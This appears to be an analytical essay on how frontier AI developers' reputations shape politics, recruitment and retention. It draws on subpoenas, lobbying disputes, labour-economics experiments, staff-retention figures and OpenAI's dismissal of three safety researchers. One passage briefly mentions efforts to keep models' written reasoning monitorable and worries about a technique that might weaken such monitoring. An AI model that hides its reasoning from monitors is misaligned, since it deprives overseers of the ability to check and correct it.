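In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, the three-person nonprofit where he worked, received one too. OpenAI issued the subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, as part of its court case against Elon Musk.

OpenAI had filed counterclaims against Musk that April. OpenAI (2025) accused him of continued attacks on the company, including a "fake takeover bid". Encode had criticised OpenAI's restructuring plan, which Musk was also suing over, and OpenAI suspected that he or another competitor was behind some of its critics. The first report, in the *San Francisco Standard*, named Mark Zuckerberg as another suspect, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

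NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas. OpenAI asked Calvin for all of his private communications about SB 53. He waited until Newsom had signed the bill before describing this on X, because he didn't want to distract from it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reprints his account. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, another small nonprofit, got a nearly identical subpoena for his communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. He said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have told it that Musk didn't.

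Kwon replied that there was "quite a lot more to the story". He said OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors, and was not suing Encode or Calvin. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Kwon played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding.

A company defending itself against a billionaire may reasonably ask who pays its critics. That explains a request for financial records much better than a request for everything a lobbyist wrote about a state bill. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the request doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, though it could still do so. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A three-person organisation that had to pay might hesitate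 before its next campaign.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, and they damaged OpenAI's reputation among its own staff. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

### Does Anthropic use safety to win favourable rules?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a company or industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. He was responding to an essay about the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and he blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought would hurt start-ups.

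The theory behind the charge is sound. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $20 million a year. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in less than three hours, but a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue would lose half its revenue. A large company might willingly pay that amount if the law drove out its small competitors.

Anthropic (2026) responded in February that the policies it supports are not for its own benefit, because "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours". It also wants transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models. SB 53, which it supported, applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law puts little burden on start-ups below that threshold, so the simple version of the charge against Anthropic does not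 hold in this case.

Anthropic's good reputation for safety makes legislators more likely to listen when it supports policies that would also benefit it commercially. It already publishes safety policies and risk reports, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. It also favours tighter export controls on AI chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. The company could sincerely believe in both policies and still profit from them.

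Anthropic's July proposal fits the charge of regulatory capture less well. It said governments should be able to fine developers and "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. This power would apply first to whichever company had the most capable model, often Anthropic itself. It would also belong to a federal government that was then fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, whereas a company trying to capture its regulator would normally wait for a friendlier government.

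Sacks's own hostility is also some evidence against his view. If Anthropic's reputation for safety was meant to win over Washington, it failed with the people in charge there. It has worked better in the states, where legislators were already writing such laws.

Leading the Future also had trouble with the White House, in its case because it had hired Vlasto, who once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that a person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News this was "a slap in the face". Leading the Future wanted allies in both parties, but the president's circle saw its money as help for the Democrats.

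### The Republican memo on data centres

In August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, sent leading AI companies a private memo headed "Ohio Data Center Risk". *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026) published the memo. Senator Jon Husted was defending a seat in Ohio against Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had spent millions of dollars on ads calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". The committee warned that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one".

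The committee wanted the companies to repair the damage by explaining "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". Industries usually ask politicians for protection, so it was remarkable for a party whose leaders had mostly resisted regulating AI to ask the AI industry to become less of a burden.

The committee had reasons to exaggerate. It wanted the companies to pay for a publicity campaign, and it needed to explain why its candidate trailed Brown by 8 points in a Fox News poll that month. Even so, a private warning to friendly companies is better evidence of what party strategists believed than a speech would be. A month later, Trump's pollster advised Republican candidates to stress the conditions they would put on data centres (Isenstadt, 2026, *Scoop: Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide*).

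The companies were already trying to look useful. Meta was launching an academy for construction trades, Anthropic was placing young people in nonprofits, and OpenAI and Microsoft were training teachers to use AI. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group that lobbies for AI regulation, argued in *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (2026) that no such programme could restore trust after years of broken promises. None of the three programmes addresses the committee's question about who pays for a data centre. Leading the Future responded to that question with another super PAC, Building the Future, which in mid-October began running ads for candidates who support data centres, including Darline Graham.

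Brown won in Ohio, although the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate. He was a well-known former senator in a good year for Democrats, so data centres may not have decided the race. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is more direct evidence because they were voting on the projects themselves.

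## Does reputation change who joins, stays and leaves?

A researcher who turns down a job at a frontier AI developer may give up millions of dollars, while voters who reject a data centre give up little of their own money. Economists can use researchers' choices to estimate what a company's reputation is worth to the people it wants to hire.

### Pricing a reputation

A compensating wage differential is the extra pay that workers require to accept a job they find less attractive. In 1776, Adam Smith gave the example of the public executioner, who earned more relative to the amount of work he did than any common tradesman because people detested the job.

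Suppose a researcher has two offers for similar work. Company A, which she thinks is careful, offers $900,000 a year. Company B, which she thinks is reckless, offers $1.2 million. If she chooses A, its better reputation is worth at least $300,000 a year to her. If B then raises its offer to $1.4 million and she accepts, A's better reputation is worth no more than $500,000 a year to her.

B doesn't necessarily have to pay that much to everyone, because recruits differ. Imagine 100 equally skilled people choosing between the two companies.

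| Number of recruits | Extra pay each needs to choose B |
|---|---|
| 30 | None |
| 30 | $100,000 |
| 25 | $300,000 |
| 15 | More than B could ever pay |

If B needs 20 people, it can hire from the 30 who don't mind its reputation and pay nothing extra, even though most recruits distrust it. If it needs 50 and pays them all the same, it must offer each of them $100,000 more, or $5 million a year. If it needs 80, the premium rises to $300,000 each, or $24 million a year. A bad reputation costs a company little while the company is small, but much more once it grows quickly or wants to hire particular people who care about its reputation.

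Real job offers differ in more than reputation. One may come with shares that could triple in value, another with more computing power or better colleagues, so a recruit's choice shows only which offer they preferred overall. Measuring how much recruits value reputation itself requires varying it while holding everything else constant.

### Experiments on employers' conduct

The economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List (2019) set up their own data-entry company to hire real workers for short, low-paid jobs. They varied the wage and told some job seekers about the company's work for good causes. That message raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work. The estimates come from just over 110 job seekers, so the exact figures could easily be wrong.

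Vanessa Burbano (2016) ran experiments with hundreds of freelancers on two online marketplaces. She told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility and compared how much pay each group asked for. In one experiment, those who were told asked for 44% less on average. The best workers lowered their asking pay the most.

Publicizing good deeds can also backfire. List and Fatemeh Momeni (2017) hired more than 1,500 online workers and found that about 20% more of them shirked when the employer advertised its charity. One explanation is that people who feel they have already done good allow themselves to behave worse. In a later experiment, Burbano told workers where their employer stood on a political controversy. Those who disagreed did less work, but those who agreed did no more. If AI researchers react the same way, a stand like Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's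 terms could demotivate staff who dislike it without making the others work harder, though it might still attract applicants.

Other researchers have studied work that people consider immoral. In the 1990s the economist Robert Frank asked students at Cornell University about pairs of jobs. The median student wanted $15,000 a year more to write advertisements for Camel cigarettes than for the American Cancer Society. The jobs were hypothetical, so the students may have exaggerated. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber (2020) provided better evidence. They used administrative data to find that wages were higher in industries that people regard as immoral, then reproduced the premium in a laboratory, where they could control the other differences between jobs. The participants who minded immoral behaviour least were the most likely to take the immoral work.

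These studies show that some people accept less pay to work for an employer they approve of, but the percentages can't be carried over to frontier AI. A freelancer who asks for 44% less might be giving up a few dollars, while a researcher on $1 million would lose $440,000 a year. Rich people can more easily give up pay for their principles, but they are also tempted by larger sums. The workers in the experiments had also read only a paragraph about the employer, whereas AI researchers often know people at every company that wants to hire them.

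### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Facebook is the best-known case from the technology industry. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In May 2019 more than half a dozen former Facebook recruiters told CNBC that 85% of graduates from leading universities had accepted the company's job offers in the 2017–18 school year, but that the share had fallen to between 35% and 55% by December 2018.

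Facebook said the figures were wrong, and CNBC published no internal records to support them. The comparison is also uneven because one figure covers a whole school year and the other stops in December, when some students were probably still deciding. Facebook's share price had also fallen by almost a fifth on one day that July, which made its offers less valuable whatever students thought of its ethics.

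Facebook's workforce still grew by 36% in the year to March 2019, which is consistent with the recruiters' accounts because a company can offset a lower acceptance rate by making more offers. To hire 100 people, Facebook would have needed 118 offers at an acceptance rate of 85% and 222 at 45%. Some decline in the rate is likely, because several former recruiters described one and had no obvious reason to invent it, but its size and cause are much less certain.

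### Which developers keep their staff

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, has published the most quoted figures on AI developers. In SignalFire (2025), Anthropic had the best retention. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the firm counted how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the company two years later. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

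The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published them in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | People joining for each one leaving (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Share of recent DeepMind leavers hired (Zeki) |
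|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% | – |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | not given | 21% |

The joining ratios are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026 and had been about 12 in spring 2023.

A ratio of 22 to 1 sounds like overwhelming loyalty, but much of it is growth. A company that starts the year with 100 people, loses 10 and ends with 150 must have hired 60, so six people joined for each one who left. In general,

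people joining per leaver = 1 + (growth rate ÷ departure rate)

With Zeki's growth rates, this implies that Anthropic loses about 7% of the staff it has at the start of each year, and OpenAI about 21%. The calculation is rough because it combines average growth since 2022 with ratios for a single year. SignalFire's older figures imply yearly losses of about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind and 18% at OpenAI. Both estimates are lower for Anthropic than for OpenAI, so growth explains only part of Anthropic's lead. SignalFire (2026) puts turnover among engineers at the biggest technology companies at about 9%.

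### Reputation or something else?

Anthropic's reputation for safety is one possible explanation for its low turnover. SignalFire's researchers suggested that some people may have moved there from DeepMind simply because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff ready for a change.

DeepMind's figures don't fit the safety explanation well. In SignalFire's data, it kept new staff almost as well as Anthropic did. Its later losses also benefited companies with very different reputations. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Anthropic gained there, but so did Mistral, a French developer that has not made safety its selling point. Meta hired nearly as many of DeepMind's leavers as Anthropic did, although the public trusts Meta less than it trusts most AI companies.

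Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures. They mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that employees expected to rise when the companies went public. None of the reasons Nolan lists is about safety. But Nolan interviewed only a few people, and researchers who left over safety might have gone to other reporters.

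A different kind of reputation does seem to matter at DeepMind, which was famous as a place to do open-ended science. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had tightened its publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left.

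There is good evidence from biology that scientists will accept lower salaries for the freedom to publish. Scott Stern (2004) collected the job offers that biologists had received, including those they turned down. Among offers to the same person, those that allowed publication paid about 25% less. Comparing offers to different people showed no discount, because the best scientists got both more money and more freedom. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of AI researchers, although it would be the best way to measure what a safety reputation is worth. It would need only a few hundred people willing to disclose the offers they refused.

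### Meta's offers as a test

In summer 2025 Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, offering some of them very large sums. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received anything like that. Angelo also reports offers of more than $100 million to AI researchers. If researchers chose employers on pay alone, Meta should have hired nearly everyone it approached.

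Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), a machine-compiled list, includes 41 publicly reported moves between frontier laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. Twenty-four were to Meta, including 13 in June 2025 and those of all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. The list doesn't cover unreported moves or people who turned down offers.

Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, arguing that doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. He said his employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. Chief executives aren't reliable sources on whether their staff are leaving. Altman said in June that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, but within weeks Meta had hired Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. Amodei's account is still plausible, because SignalFire's data showed that Anthropic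 was keeping its staff well before Meta's campaign.

Even so, staying at Anthropic was not much of a financial sacrifice. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Ignoring dilution, an employee with $30 million in shares in March would have had about $90 million six months later. Someone who expected a rise like that could have turned Meta down out of self-interest. The refusals show that these people preferred Anthropic's whole package, including the shares, to Meta's cash.

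People at companies without Anthropic's reputation also turned down offers from Meta. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly rejected one worth as much as $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputed. He joined Meta that October. His case suggests that one refusal may not mean much, since the recruit may only be waiting for a better time or offer.

Anthropic's share offering in autumn 2026 allows a cleaner test of why employees stay. The offering created hundreds of millionaires, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). Once employees can sell their shares freely, waiting for the company to go public is no longer a reason to stay. If departures remain as low in 2027, it will be more likely that people stay for the mission, their colleagues or the company's conduct.

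Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After five such conversations, he said, "the other company gets really sick of it". This could put pressure on competitors to behave better, if recruits really are refusing them over their conduct. But recruits who have the conversation at their new boss's request will find it easier to mention principles than share prices, so competitors have reason to discount some of what they hear.

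### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

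OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information, broken its policies and lost its trust. On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not say publicly what any of the three had done.

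The researchers gave their account on 8 October in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they acted outside the mandates of their jobs.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. The letter also says that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

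Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and the executive's messages stayed mixed in with her own. She said she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive one.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Safety researchers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but new designs may make that impossible. Balesni said he had discussed this work with senior people at OpenAI, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

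They also responded to rumours. On 1 September *The Information* had published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised worries about monitoring. The three denied leaking it and said the article had damaged their own work. They had also heard allegations about a memo to the board, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised the allegations with them.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe rules that were still changing and norms that everyone followed. If the researchers broke a written rule by doing what their colleagues had always done, OpenAI's statement would be accurate, and the researchers would still be right that nobody had previously lost a job for it. It would then matter whether OpenAI enforced the same rule against staff whose work was less inconvenient to the company.

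Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has published neither the policies nor the findings. Employers often stay silent to protect former staff, but that reason is weaker here because these three have discussed their cases in public. OpenAI may still have secrets to protect. The researchers' account has more detail that someone could prove false, such as Wang's request to IT, which counts somewhat in their favour but doesn't establish why the company acted.

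OpenAI's treatment of METR will be easier to check. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a pretext to cut that access.

### Did people leave or stop applying?

No published figures measure how the dismissals affected applications or departures at OpenAI. Zeki compiled its data in August and SignalFire published in June. Wang warned that the message to remaining staff was to keep quiet or "you could be next", and the letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak. These accounts come from people with a grievance, though they probably know their former colleagues well.

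A useful study would compare departures among OpenAI's safety researchers before and after October with departures among its other engineers and among safety researchers elsewhere. It would also have to account for Anthropic's share offering, which came only weeks later and gave people another reason to prefer Anthropic. Counting signatures on open letters would be easier. The researchers say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". If far fewer sign the next one, fear is a possible explanation.

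Earlier departures from OpenAI could reflect its reputation, the closure of its safety teams, or both. By August 2024, about half of its roughly 30 staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024). That is far more than ordinary turnover. But OpenAI was also closing the teams they might have worked on, which gives people a reason to leave whatever they think of the company's reputation. It disbanded one safety team in May 2024, another that October and a third in February 2026, according to The Next Web, which later reported that the company's head of safety was also leaving.

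When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought him back. Without him, a pending sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion was at risk. OpenAI had faced years of public criticism by January 2026, when three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab returned to the company, as Fortune (2026) reports. Reputation may have large effects on safety researchers and small ones on everyone else, a difference that a company-wide retention rate would hide.

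### Who ends up inside the company

A company that advertises its concern for safety attracts people who care about safety. Some of them will later decide that it has fallen short and say so. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI hoping that it would behave more responsibly as AI grew more powerful, and gradually lost trust in its leaders. Fortune reports that he and other former employees later told a court that OpenAI was betraying the mission that had attracted them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic also fits this pattern. Platformer describes similar hiring at Meta, Google and Twitter, which recruited idealistic workers to build safeguards into their products.

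The number of public critics is therefore a poor measure of how badly a company behaves. A developer that hires nobody who worries about AI will have few whistleblowers, however reckless it is. Harsh criticism from former Anthropic or OpenAI staff is partly a result of whom those companies hired, and silence from another company's former staff is weak evidence that it behaves well.

A bad reputation can make this worse. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation declines, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the most likely to complain. Suppose a developer has 20 employees who might report a serious danger, and each has an independent one in ten chance of noticing it and speaking up. The chance that at least one does so is 88%, but it falls to 41% if a bad reputation drives 15 of them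 away. The laboratory experiment by Schneider and colleagues is consistent with this, since the people who took the immoral work were those who minded it least.

Success may also make a company's good reputation less useful for selecting committed employees. When Anthropic was small and its shares were a risky bet, joining it was some evidence of commitment. Now even someone who doesn't care about safety has strong financial reasons to apply. Amodei seems to see the problem. Mills reported in August 2026 that Anthropic asks job candidates a blunt question about money because Amodei worries that people are coming for the wrong reasons. But candidates who mainly want money can prepare for the question. Lower pay would be a better filter, but Anthropic would then lose principled people who also want high pay.

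### Should safety-minded people join at all?

People who fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether to work for the companies building it. Those in favour argue that the companies will build it anyway, and that it is better if careful people work there. Insiders can test models that outsiders never see and can warn the public if something goes wrong. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed counted its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and its work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements.

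How much good an employee does depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. At Anthropic, the next candidate for a safety post probably cares about safety too. At a company with a bad reputation, the next candidate may not, so a careful person could make a bigger difference there. But managers there are also less likely to listen, and a safety researcher achieves little at either company if managers ignore them.

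Critics of joining these developers answer that safety work can speed up the technology it is meant to restrain, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product. They add that employing respected safety researchers makes a developer look more trustworthy to recruits, legislators and the public, whether or not it follows their advice. OpenAI's former safety team arguably lent the company its reputation in this way while, by insiders' accounts, getting far less computing power than the company had promised.

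Money may also change people's minds, since someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares has a strong reason to conclude that the company is doing its best. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years before leaving, presumably long enough for their shares to vest. Some may have needed that long to see the problems, and others may have waited for the money.

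In 2024 this dispute reached 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with social impact. After the revelations about OpenAI's exit agreements, critics wanted the charity to remove the company from its job board. It kept listing OpenAI posts that dealt directly with safety or security. That distinction is reasonable if the company lets people in those posts do the work it hired them for. Before accepting, a candidate can ask how much computing power the team actually received last year, whether its members can publish without permission, and what the written rules are for talking to outside evaluators.
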